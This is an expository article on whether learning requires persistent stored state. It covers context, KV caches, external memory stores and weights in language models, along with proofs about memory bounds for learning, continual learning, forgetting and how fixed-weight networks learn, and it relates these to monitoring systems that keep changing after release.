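# Whether learning requires persistent stored state, and what this means for monitoring systems that keep learning

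## What learning, memory and stored state mean

A system learns when its experience changes how it behaves later. A child who has touched a hot stove keeps away from stoves, and a chatbot corrected on the spelling of a name gets it right for the rest of the conversation. Because time passes between the experience and the changed behaviour, something has to preserve the effect of the experience in the meantime. In animals, changes in the brain do this. In an artificial intelligence system, the effect can be preserved in several different places, depending on the product.

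Where a system stores what it learns matters to anyone who has to check it. Developers test a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) before releasing it, and the results apply to later behaviour only if the system stays the same. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that current testing treats systems as fixed at release, although long conversations and memory features already let them change in use. Monitoring a changing system requires knowing what in it can change, how long a change lasts, and who can read or erase it.

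### Two ways to define learning

A functional definition of learning mentions only behaviour and its causes. In *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (2022), the psychologists De Houwer and Hughes offer a very broad one, under which a system learns when regular features of its environment change the way it responds. De Houwer explained the reason for this approach in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*. Most people picture learning as a mechanism for storing information, which makes different systems hard to compare because they probably store information by different means.

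A mechanistic definition also requires experience to leave a lasting change inside the learner, whether or not behaviour shows it. The usual argument for this requirement is latent learning. In a classic experiment of 1930, rats explored a maze with no food in it and showed no sign of having learned anything. When food appeared later, the earlier exploring helped them find it, so something in the rats must have lasted. A supporter of the functional definition can accept this and still leave the internal change out of the definition, partly because an observer can see a rat's behaviour but cannot easily see what changed inside it. Changes inside a neural network are easier to observe, because anyone who has its files can compare them before and after learning.

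Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, apply the mechanistic demand to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. They reserve "internalized memory" for a durable change in the part of the agent that processes every future input, and they call stored notes a "memo". They compare the memo to a diary, where a written lesson is available only when the writer opens the right page, rather than everywhere, as it would be if the writer had absorbed it. The accompanying test is to remove the notes and see what competence remains. An agent that learns only by taking notes will always be left with the competence it began with. Xu and colleagues grant that the agent and its notes together may improve a great deal, and even that a model can work out an abstract rule from text it is given.

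Part of the disagreement over whether language models learn in use therefore depends on how learning is defined, not on experimental results. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), Brown and colleagues introduced the term "in-context learning" in 2020 for a model's ability to perform a new task from a few examples or instructions in its input, with no further training. This counts as learning on the functional definition, but not on the one Xu and colleagues prefer, because nothing has been internalised.

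Two papers conclude that in-context learning fits a mathematical definition of learning, but each adds a reservation. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, used the "probably approximately correct" standard, which requires that a learner with enough examples will, with high probability, make few errors. They proved that a model can meet this standard without being changed, under mild assumptions and provided that its training data mixed many hidden tasks. However, they described the process as "more about identifying the task than about learning it". de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, also concludes that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition, but found in large-scale experiments that it generalised poorly to unseen tasks. That finding may not hold for later models, but the conclusion about the definition does not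 depend on which models are tested.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) would be an odd question if "learning" had its functional sense in both places. The functional sense is the better starting point for asking what learning requires, because it does not define learning by where the result is stored.

### Where a language model can hold what it has met

A neural network turns input into output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and produces its answer one token at a time. Its context is the text it receives for one computation, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. The maximum size of the context is called the context window, which OpenAI's developer documentation defines as the most tokens a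 single request can use, including input, output and any tokens the model uses for reasoning.

A transformer, the network design behind most language models, computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and uses them to process later tokens. Software keeps these vectors in a KV cache to avoid computing them again. In one model with four billion weights, the cache takes up 136 kilobytes per token, according to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The text and the weights determine everything in the cache, even though it looks like a memory. When Qasim and colleagues had six models generate 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, each time taking the most probable token, the outputs were identical. Their shortcut for rebuilding the cache uses one saved vector per token, but in layers that attend only to a sliding window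 of recent text, it also needs each token's position within the window.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the company holds cache entries in memory for five minutes or an hour and then deletes them. If no entry matches a request, the service processes the full text again, which takes longer and costs more but loses no information.

An external store is a collection of files, notes or database entries outside the weights. Usually, software writes entries to the store during one session, then in a later session searches for entries that resemble the current question and copies them into the context. Writers draw the boundaries differently. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts KV caches as external memory, in a layer between the context and the weights. For the question of what learning needs, it makes more sense to group a cache with the text it came from, since either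 can replace the other.

### State, and three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues bring these places under one description. A session is a stretch of interaction that shares a single context. After turn $t$ of session $s$, the system has a state $z_{s,t}$, which may include earlier inputs and outputs, notes, weights and other settings. When an input $x$ arrives, the system draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on both:

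$$y \sim p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

The input, the output and any feedback $r$ from the environment then change the state according to some update rule $U$:

$$z_{s,t+1} = U(z_{s,t},\, x_{s,t},\, y_{s,t},\, r_{s,t})$$

In a frozen system, the state never changes, so $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for every turn and session. Its answers can still vary because each is drawn at random, but the probability of each answer depends only on the input, regardless of who asks or how many conversations came before.

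The first formula implies that all learning must appear as a difference in the state $z$. Suppose two histories differ only in that one contains a certain experience. If both leave the system in the same state, it will respond to every later input with the same probabilities, so the experience has had no effect. In this wide sense, learning requires state almost by definition. The argument leaves open how large the difference must be (there are proofs about that), how long it must last and which part of $z$ must hold it. It also leaves open where the system ends, since whoever applies the formula has to decide what to count as $z$ and what to count as $x$.

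Pacchiardi and colleagues then sort continual learning, which is learning that goes on after release, into three levels according to what changes.

| Kind of learning | Original label | What changes | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-based | CL1 | The text in the current context | Until the session ends | A chatbot that follows a correction from earlier in the conversation |
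| Storage-based | CL2 | An external store | Across sessions, until someone or something edits the store | A chatbot's saved memories; an agent's files of instructions to itself |
| Weight-based | CL3 | The model's weights | Across sessions, until a later update overwrites it | A model that keeps training on its own experience after release |

The original third level is a little wider than the name "weight-based" suggests. It covers every parameter of the system, including how an agent's components connect, so it includes an agent that rewrites its own program even if its weights do not change. It excludes single rounds of extra training started by a user and new versions released by a developer, because in those cases the system is not adapting by itself. The levels also differ in which users a change affects. A context normally belongs to one user, while developers can keep a store or a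 set of weights separate for each user or pool them. If they pool them, one person's conversations may change the answers that everybody gets.

Real systems combine the levels. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) describes a classifier whose weights stay fixed after initial training. As new classes arrive, software stores a few labelled examples of each, and by default the model receives the whole store as context for every query. A class gets zero probability until its examples are in the store, after which the model can choose it. The learning lasts because the examples are stored, and it affects answers through the context. The distinction between context and weights can also be unclear. Under test-time training, which *Continual Learning in Transition* discusses alongside in-context learning, a model changes some of its weights while it is answering. If nobody keeps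 the altered weights, the change may last only as long as the conversation.

### Forgetting

In a model's weights, unlike in transcripts and notes, the same numbers serve many abilities at once. Training on something new changes weights that an old ability depended on, and the old ability can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Pacchiardi and colleagues class it as "unbalanced specialisation", in which gains in one domain cause losses in others. Clearing a context at the end of a session returns the system to its condition before the lesson, whereas overwriting weights leaves it without an ability it used to have. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models of four and eight billion weights on twenty facts in sequence, so that each new fact went into weights that earlier facts had already changed, and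 measured how well the earlier facts survived.

The stability-plasticity trade-off underlies catastrophic forgetting. Plasticity is how easily a system learns new things, stability is how well it keeps what it has learned, and increasing one tends to reduce the other. On one theory of the brain, which Xu and colleagues take as a model for agents, the hippocampus records single episodes quickly while the neocortex slowly absorbs general patterns from them, much of it during sleep. Engineers try to limit forgetting by penalising changes that would damage earlier learning, training the updated model to imitate the old one, adding capacity for new material, or replaying old material alongside the new; *Cortex* (2026) reviews such methods. In its experiments, freezing the old weights did not protect earlier edits, because frozen weights still take part in a computation that later updates can change,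 but replaying old queries helped substantially. An external store can avoid overwriting by only adding entries, but stale and poor entries then pile up and begin to dominate search results, as *Continual Learning in Transition* points out, so someone still has to decide what to discard.

### A lesson through a stateless interface

Developers send requests to a commercial model through a programming interface that, in its basic form, is stateless. Each request is handled independently, so the developer's program has to send the full conversation every time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this as the default, and OpenAI describes each of its text generation requests as "independent and stateless".

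Suppose a user teaches a model an invented plural rule through such an interface. Nouns for living things take "zu" at the front, and all other nouns take "ri" at the end. The user never states the rule. In the first request, the user gives four examples, among them "talm", a dog, with the plural "zutalm", and "pesk", a stone, with the plural "peskri", and asks for the plural of "dov", a bird. The model guesses "dovri", the server returns the answer, and the model keeps nothing from the exchange. The user types that the right form is "zudov" and asks for the plural of "hent", a fish. The client sends a second request, which contains the examples, the first question, the wrong answer, the correction and the new question. The model processes all of it from the beginning and answers "zuhent".

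By the functional definition something has learned, for the answer about the fish depends on the earlier lesson and nobody had supplied that plural. What has learned depends on where one draws the line. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $h_t$ for the transcript after turn $t$:

- For the model alone, the state is $\theta$ throughout, and the output follows $p(\,\cdot \mid \theta,\, (h_t, x))$. The model is frozen and the lesson is part of a long input.
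- For the model and the client's transcript together, the state is $(\theta, h_t)$, and the output follows $p(\,\cdot \mid (\theta, h_t),\, x)$. The state grows with every turn, and this larger system learns.

The two expressions give the same probabilities. Only the brackets have moved.

Now the client deletes the transcript and asks for the plural of "hent" again. The request contains only the question, so the odds of each answer are what they were before the lesson. The learning is gone, even though no weights have changed. Anthropic also lets clients write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so a client could invent the whole lesson, including the wrong guess, and the model would be just as likely to answer "zuhent". If the client swapped the two endings throughout the transcript, the model would probably follow the opposite rule. Past experience affects an answer only through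 the state it leaves behind, so a forged state can have the same effect as a genuine one.

"Stateless" describes who keeps the transcript. OpenAI will also keep it on its own servers, by default for 30 days for single responses and without that limit for conversation objects. Anthropic has a trial feature that holds a conversation until five minutes pass without a request, and deletes it within an hour of its last use. Even when OpenAI stores the earlier turns, it bills all of them as input each time, which is consistent with the model having to process them again. The model learns the same thing from the transcript wherever it is stored, but deleting the client's copy does not remove what was learned if the provider has another copy.

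The word "memory" tends to blur three questions. The first is whether anything must persist between an experience and the behaviour it changes, and if so, how much and for how long. The second is whether what persists must be in the weights, or whether text can serve the same purpose. The third is whether it must be inside the system at all, or whether a transcript on someone else's computer is enough.

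## Proofs about how much memory learning needs

Proofs can establish the minimum amount of information that must persist between an experience and the behaviour it changes. The simplest proof only counts bits. Harder proofs show that working out an answer can take far more memory than storing it, and that learning many tasks in sequence can take about as much memory as storing the data from all of them.

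### Counting the bits between past and future

Suppose that when an experience is over, a system's state can take at most $2^m$ different values, so that it holds at most $m$ bits. Whatever the past contributes to later answers has to pass through that state:

$$\text{past} \to \text{state} \to \text{later answers}$$

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that a later step in such a chain cannot contain more information about the past than an earlier step. The later answers therefore carry at most $m$ bits about the past. If $m = 0$, the state has only one possible value, so the system is frozen and has learned nothing.

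The argument holds for any learning mechanism and any amount of computation, provided that $m$ covers every way information can pass from the past to the future and that the later questions do not contain the information that was to be learned.

As an example, take a learner that sees 1,000 numbered pictures, each with a yes/no label decided by a coin toss. It may keep 100 bits, and later it has to give the label of every picture. Let $e$ be its average error rate. Answers with error rate $e$ carry at least $1 - H(e)$ bits each about the labels, where

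$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes/no event with probability $e$. Because the coin tosses are independent, these amounts add up, and the total cannot exceed what the learner kept:

$$1000\,(1 - H(e)) \le 100$$

So $1 - H(e)$ is at most 0.1, which means $e$ is at least about 0.316 and average accuracy is at most about 68%. Storing the first 100 labels and guessing the rest gives 55%. Dividing the pictures into 100 groups of ten and storing the majority label of each group gives about 62%. With 500 bits, the limit on accuracy rises to 89%, and perfect recall requires all 1,000 bits.

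The bound depends on the coin tosses because it applies to information that the system has to get from the experience itself. If every picture of a cat had the label "yes", a system that could already recognise cats might need only a bit or two to pick the right rule. Wies and colleagues similarly describe in-context learning as mostly identifying a task, and a few bits can be enough to select an ability that training has already put into the weights.

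*Context Channel Capacity* (Cheng, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a network that learns one task after another. If the tasks are independent, and each update uses only the current weights and the current task's data, then the information the weights hold about the first task cannot increase. Lost information can return only if the network is trained on the old data again. The weights also have a fixed capacity of at most 32 bits each in a common number format, and much less in practice. Four billion weights could hold at most 128 billion bits, so if each task needed a million bits of its own, the network could not stay above chance on more than 128,000 independent tasks. The inequality allows a network to lose nothing until its capacity runs out, so it does not support Cheng's claim to have proved that forgetting is inevitable.

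### Working out an answer can take more memory than storing it

Counting bits gives the minimum memory needed to store what has been learned. A learner may need much more memory while it is still learning, as Raz (2016) proved for a task called parity learning in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*.

The learner has to discover a secret string $x$ of $n$ zeros and ones. Each sample consists of a random string $a$ of the same length and a single bit $b$. The bit is 0 if $a$ and $x$ both have a one in an even number of positions, and 1 if that number is odd. If the secret is 1011 and the sample string is 1101, they share ones in the first and last positions, so $b = 0$. The learner can always get a new sample that is as useful as an old one, but it can't look at an old sample again unless it stored that sample.

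Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, treats each sample as an equation about $x$. It needs only about $n$ samples, but storing $n$ equations of about $n$ bits each takes about $n^2$ bits of memory. A brute-force learner stores one candidate for $x$, tests it on fresh samples and moves to the next candidate if that one fails. This takes little more than $n$ bits of memory, but the learner may have to test all $2^n$ candidates.

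Raz proved that any learner with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory needs exponentially many samples to find the secret. More exactly, for every constant $c < 1/20$ there is some $\alpha > 0$ such that a learner with at most $cn^2$ bits of memory and at most $2^{\alpha n}$ samples finds the secret with probability at most of order $2^{-\alpha n}$.

For $n = 1{,}000$, the secret takes 1,000 bits to store and the threshold is 40,000 bits. A learner could have room for thirty-nine copies of the secret and still be unable to find it in any reasonable time. Plain Gaussian elimination would use about a million bits, and Raz mentions a version that needs about a quarter of that. The more exact statement of the theorem extends the result to anything below 50,000 bits, but it doesn't settle whether fast learning is possible between 50,000 and 250,000 bits. It also doesn't specify $\alpha$, so it gives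 no exact number of samples for this $n$. Brute force would have to search $2^{1000}$ candidates, a number with 302 digits.

The outline of the proof shows where $n^2$ comes from. Suppose a learner's memory records only equations about $x$, and consider one particular memory state that holds a good deal of information about $x$. A random sample brings the learner closer to that state only if it fits the equations recorded there, which is exponentially unlikely. This has to happen a number of times proportional to $n$, so the chance of ever reaching that state is about $2^{-\Omega(n^2)}$, where $\Omega(n^2)$ means at least some constant times $n^2$. If the learner's memory is a small enough multiple of $n^2$ bits, it has so few states that the total chance of reaching any such state is still tiny. The hard part is showing that a learner with any other kind of memory can do no better, which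 Raz did by showing how to imitate an arbitrary learner with one that records only equations.

Raz also turned the theorem into an encryption scheme. Two people share a secret key $x$ and use the bits $b$ to hide their messages. An eavesdropper with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory cannot find the key unless the scheme is in use for an exponentially long time, even if it sees every earlier $a$ and $b$ and has unlimited computing power. A learner that has access to enough evidence will therefore still fail to learn if it cannot store enough of that evidence at once.

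Later work extended the result beyond parity. *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal, 2017) developed a general method for proving such results for problems with many possible answers that look almost unrelated on random samples. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023), researchers now have similar bounds for decision trees, low-degree polynomials and parity with noisy labels, and for learners with a small quantum memory as well as an ordinary one.

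Parity is an extreme case, since a sample is almost worthless without many others to combine it with. Averages are more ordinary, and there the gap is smaller. Wu, Wang and Deng (2026), in *The Cost of Working Memory in Streaming Mean Estimation*, studied a learner that sees $N$ noisy measurements of an unknown point with $D$ coordinates and can carry $m$ bits from one measurement to the next. Up to constant factors, and as long as the total is below a fixed cap, the best achievable squared error is

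$$2^{-2m/D} + \frac{D}{N} + \frac{D^2\log(eD)}{N(D+m)}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. The term on the left is the error from writing the answer in only $m$ bits, and the middle term is ordinary sampling error. The term on the right is the price of working with limited memory. At each step the learner has to squeeze its current estimate, and the evidence it needs to improve that estimate, into the same $m$ bits, and some evidence is lost each time. Take $D = 1{,}000$ and ignore the constants. With two bits per coordinate, the price of limited memory is more than twice the sampling error, and with ten bits per coordinate it is smaller than the sampling error.

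For a fixed, sufficiently small error, storing the answer takes on the order of $D$ bits, while computing it from close to the minimum number of samples takes on the order of $D\log D$ bits. A learner short of memory can compensate by using about $\log D$ times as much data, rather than exponentially more. In one dimension, this tradeoff disappears. Wu and colleagues also cite a September 2026 manuscript in which OpenAI proved bounds on memory and samples for a regression problem.

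### Learning tasks one after another

In continual learning, a system meets one body of data after another and should still handle the early ones at the end. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, proved that in the worst case this takes memory of order

$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}$$

where

- $k$ is the number of tasks;
- $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of rules that the learner has to consider, meaning the largest number of data points that rules in the class can label in every possible combination;
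- $b$ is the number of bits needed to write down one data point;
- $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that the learner may have on each task.

The conditions favor the learner. It can use unlimited samples and computation during each task, and only the memory it carries into the next task is limited. One rule in the class is also guaranteed to fit every task perfectly, and writing that rule down takes only about $db$ bits.

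Suppose there are 100 tasks, $d$ is 1,000, each data point takes 100 bits and the permitted error is 1%. Ignoring constant factors, the rule that solves all the tasks takes 100,000 bits to store, but a learner that meets the tasks in sequence needs a billion bits, roughly enough to store a sufficient training set for every task. In the worst case, then, a learner cannot save much memory by compressing what it has seen.

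Learning with little memory is hard because the learner does not know which details of the early tasks will matter until the last task arrives. Chen and colleagues formalize this with three imaginary people who pass messages in one direction. Alice sees the first $k$ tasks and sends the learner's memory to Bob. Bob sees the last task, updates the memory and sends it to Charlie, who has to label a test point. Any memory limit that makes Charlie fail therefore makes the learner fail too.

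In a simplified version of the proof, the data fall into $k$ blocks, and each block has $d$ cells with many points in each. The correct rule labels every point 1 except in one special block, where each cell has one point labeled 1 and the rest labeled 0. Alice sees one point from every cell of every block, all labeled 1, and doesn't know which block is special. Bob can tell from his task which block is special, and he sees half of the points in each of its cells, all labeled 0. Charlie then gets a point from the special block and has to decide whether it is Alice's point in that cell or one of Bob's zeros.

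If Alice sends much less than $kd$ bits, she can convey almost nothing about most of her $kd$ points, probably including the one Charlie needs. Bob then cannot pass that point on, so he has to describe his own large set of zeros well enough for Charlie to recognise a member of it, which also takes about $kd$ bits. One of the two messages must therefore be long. The full proof replaces single points with lines in a grid, so that Alice needs about $b$ bits for each item rather than a fraction of a bit. It also packs many blocks into each task, so that a learner with an error allowance of $\varepsilon$ cannot give up on any of them, and this is where the $1/\varepsilon$ comes from.

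The proof fails without Charlie. With only two people, Alice could send Bob any rule that fits her own tasks, in about $db$ bits. Bob could then use his own labels for the points he has seen and Alice's rule for everything else, and make no errors. But this combined rule might take an enormous number of bits to write down, and a learner has to fit its final answer into memory too. The proof counts those bits by having Bob send a message to Charlie.

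### Going through the data again

The learner needs much less memory if it can go through the tasks more than once. In the simplified example, it remembers only which block turned out to be special on the first pass, which takes about seven bits for 100 blocks. On the second pass, it ignores the other blocks and stores only the $d$ points it needs.

Chen and colleagues give a method that works for any class of rules. On each pass, the learner trains a new rule on a small sample weighted toward the points that earlier rules got wrong, and at the end the rules vote. With $c$ passes, the method needs about $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}\,db$ memory, ignoring smaller factors. In the example with 100 tasks and 1% error, $k/\varepsilon$ is 10,000, so $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}$ is 100 with four passes and 10 with eight. Once $c$ reaches about $4\log(k/\varepsilon)$, or 37 passes here, the memory is close to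 what a single task would need.

This saving depends on letting the learner answer with a vote, which need not itself be a rule in the class. Chen and colleagues prove that if the learner must output a rule from the class, $c$ passes can reduce the worst-case memory requirement by a factor of at most about $c^3$. Their proof uses tasks in which the learner can understand each clue only after finding the one before, so each extra pass takes it only a little further. Neural networks don't have to output a rule from a fixed class, so the more favourable result is the relevant one for them.

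How much repetition helps also depends on the problem. For parity, Lyu and colleagues proved that a learner making any fixed number of passes still needs on the order of $n^2$ bits of memory, unless it takes exponentially many samples. The constants in their general theorem are too weak to give a useful figure for $n = 1{,}000$. Lyu and colleagues also found a method that needs about $n^2/\log q$ bits with $q$ passes, so memory falls very slowly as passes are added. *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (2026) proves a lower bound on the memory needed to detect a pattern hidden in random data, and this bound is inversely proportional to the number of passes.

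Chen and colleagues suggest that their method supports replay as a remedy for forgetting. In many applications, though, replay requires storing the old data, and that storage counts toward the total memory. Replay saves memory only when the learner encounters the same material again without having stored it, as when a robot returns to the same building.

### Whether a perfect continual learner needs perfect memory

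In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) described each task by the set of model parameter settings that are good enough for it. They defined a learner as optimal if, after every task, its current setting belongs to the sets for all the tasks so far.

The learner does not know which settings the next task will accept. If it remembers only one acceptable setting and the next task rules that one out, it may be unable to find another that also suits the earlier tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an optimal learner must have "perfect memory", meaning that it can reconstruct at least one example of every distinct kind of setting that the tasks so far have not ruled out. The requirement holds, for example, if for every kind of setting some possible task accepts only that kind.

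Despite its name, the definition requires much less than a recording of everything that happened. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, and each task requires it to lie within some interval. The overlap of any number of intervals is itself an interval, so the learner can discard all its data and store just two endpoints. Chen and colleagues note that, in their terms, Knoblauch and colleagues prove a lower bound on memory of only order $db$, which does not grow with the number of tasks.

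Knoblauch and colleagues also claim that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. Their main example does not support this. It uses linear models, for which linear inequalities define each task's region. A learner that has kept all the inequalities can use linear programming to find, in polynomial time, a setting that satisfies them, so the difficulty in this example is storing the inequalities rather than computing a solution.

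### Worst cases and ordinary forgetting

A worst-case theorem shows that every learner with too little memory will fail on some sequence of tasks, but not that it will fail on ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds often predict practical difficulty poorly, especially in machine learning. In their hard case, the last task depends on one arbitrary detail from the past, whereas real tasks often share structure that a learner can store once and reuse.

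In *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025) analysed an easier case, where a small network learns a sequence of tasks that interfere little because their data lie in perpendicular directions. They proved explicit limits on how much the network forgets. These limits depend on the network's width, the number of tasks, the amount of data and the length of training.

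Forgetting can also have causes other than a shortage of memory. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) separates three causes: conflict between tasks, limited capacity, and the training method. When tasks required different answers to the same inputs, all the forgetting came from conflict, even though the network could replay all its old data. When the tasks had separate inputs but shared a very narrow network, all of it came from limited capacity. In a mixed sequence with naive training, a little over half came from conflict and the rest from the training method. Extra capacity would have helped only in the second experiment.

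### What the proofs count as memory

None of these theorems depends on where the bits are stored. Chen and colleagues model the learner's memory as a string of bits, and Knoblauch and colleagues let their learner keep any kind of additional information alongside its parameters. A transcript or a file can meet the memory requirement as well as weights can, so the theorems don't rule out learning in a network whose weights stay fixed. They also don't specify how much energy, or any other resource, it takes to store a bit.

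Raz does not count the sample the learner is currently reading as memory, and Wu and colleagues do not count the program or a clock that shows how many measurements have gone by. An AI agent has similar uncounted resources, including its original weights, the date, and any web page it can revisit.

Limiting an agent's notes file to 1,000 bits caps what it can carry from one session to the next at 1,000 bits only if the developer resets everything else and the agent cannot find its old material again with a search tool. Even then, the cap does not limit how much the stored information can change the agent's behavior. A single bit is enough to switch a system between two ways of behaving that its weights already support.

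## How a network with fixed weights can learn

The lower bounds on memory apply wherever a system stores its bits, so they don't rule out learning in a network whose weights stay fixed. Researchers showed in 1990 that such a network can learn. It stores what it learns in its activations, the temporary signals that its units pass to one another while it runs.

### Turning a weight into a signal

A recurrent network feeds some of its activity back into itself, so a signal from one step can affect the next. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the usual learning algorithms, which work by changing weights. Backpropagation is the standard method of calculating how each weight should change to reduce errors. As a demonstration, they converted a network that learned by backpropagation into one whose weights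 never change.

Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, describe how to convert a single connection so that it can learn with fixed weights. An ordinary connection multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$, and a learning rule outside the network adjusts $w$ after each error. The designer first replaces that rule with a small recurrent network that computes the new value of $w$ from the input, the output, the error and the old value, which now circulates as a signal in a loop. The designer then replaces the connection with a unit that multiplies $x$ by the circulating $w$, so that only signals have to change.

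Suppose the connection should learn to double its input, and the rule adds half the error times the input:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.5\,(t - wx)\,x$$

where $t$ is the correct answer. If $w$ starts at 0 and every training input is 1, so that $t = 2$, then $w$ goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. The outputs are the same whether $w$ is a weight or a signal, but resetting the signals erases the lesson only in the converted network. There the weights hold the learning rule, and the signals hold what the rule has learned so far.

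### Training a network to learn

A network built this way runs a learning rule that somebody chose in advance. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) instead used training to find the rule. They trained a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the error. The network received examples of one function, then of another, across a series of functions. At each step it received a new input and the correct answer to the previous input, and had to predict the current answer. The correct answers came one step late so that the network could not simply copy them. To do well on an unfamiliar function, it had to use the earlier examples to identify the function.

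For quadratic functions of two variables, training took 25,000 passes through 128 functions. The trained network had 5,373 weights and needed about 35 examples to learn a new quadratic function. Its typical error over whole test sequences, including the early guesses, was about 0.026 on outputs between 0.2 and 0.8.

Of the designs tested, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM) worked. Its memory cells contain a loop with a weight of exactly 1, so a stored signal neither fades nor grows, and gates control when new information enters. Two simpler recurrent designs, which also have loops, failed even on a set of 14 simple logical functions. The network therefore needs a loop that can hold a signal steady for as long as the lesson lasts.

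Younger and colleagues looked at what the memory cells contained. One network, which had to learn any of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, represented them with a binary code across four units. This was the most compact binary code possible, because distinguishing sixteen functions takes at least four bits. Another network, which had to learn functions with three adjustable numbers each, stored three continuous values.

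### Learning from reward

These networks received the correct answer after every guess. In 2016, two groups showed that networks with fixed weights can also learn from reward alone. They used problems called bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose chances of paying out are unknown. A good player tries each machine for a while and then favours the better one.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network on 20,000 two-machine problems of 100 plays each. Its inputs were its last choice, the resulting reward and the number of the current play. They then set the learning rate to zero, which fixed the weights, and gave the network new problems. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms designed for such problems, though more than the Gittins index, which is optimal under suitable assumptions.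 These results average the best five of 100 training runs, which the researchers picked by their performance on separate test problems. When they removed the reward from its inputs, the network did no better than chance. Its success therefore depended on evidence from the current problem, rather than on a fixed habit acquired in training.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes the weights as encoding a fast learning algorithm and the activations as storing its current state, as the builders of the earlier networks did. With ten slot machines and 100 plays, the network averaged 83.5 units of reward, compared with 82.8 for an approximation to the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 plays, it averaged 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the approximation. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that method,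 so the shortfall came from the training and not from what the activations could hold.

Training can produce such an algorithm without anyone specifying it. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training a network to maximise its total reward over several attempts at the same task favours early exploration, because the information gained helps in later attempts.

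Fixed-weight learning also complicates neuroscience, because researchers usually look for learning in changes to synapses, the connections between neurons. In *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2020) trained networks that could then learn to imitate new patterns without changing their weights. They suggest that slow synaptic change does not easily explain how quickly people and animals adapt. Capone (2026) built a recurrent system in which the activity of one network encodes the weight changes of another. In an earlier version of that work, *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (2024), an agent whose recurrent connections were cut could head for its target only from nearby. These studies don't establish that brains learn this way, but they do mean that stable synapses are not evidence against learning.

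### Context as an implicit change of weights

A transformer handles earlier text differently from a recurrent network. At each layer, an operation called attention compares a query vector for the current token with the key vectors of earlier tokens, then adds in those tokens' value vectors, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query better. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's result separately. Earlier text therefore affects the MLP only by changing the vector it receives from attention.

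Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out what change to the MLP's weights would have the same effect as the text. They define a contextual layer as any layer that can process a token $x$ either alone, with output $A(x)$, or along with a context $C$, with output $A(C,x)$. Attention is one example. A contextual block is a contextual layer followed by a neural network, which begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. The context vector is the difference that the context makes to the layer's output:

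$$\delta A = A(C,x) - A(x)$$

Write $A$ for $A(x)$. To replace the context, a weight change $\Delta W$ has to satisfy

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A = W\,(A + \delta A)$$

and one that does so is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A^{\top}}{\|A\|^2}$$

The numerator is a column of numbers times a row, which gives a matrix. Multiplying this matrix by $A$ produces the factor $A^{\top}A = \|A\|^2$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $W\,\delta A$, exactly the contribution that the context would have made.

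Let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, $A = (1, 0)$ and $\delta A = (0, 0.5)$. With the context, the MLP receives $(1, 0.5)$, and multiplying by the identity leaves it unchanged. Without the context, the formula gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so that

$$(W + \Delta W)A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

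Both calculations give $(1, 0.5)$, and everything that follows in the block is therefore the same too.

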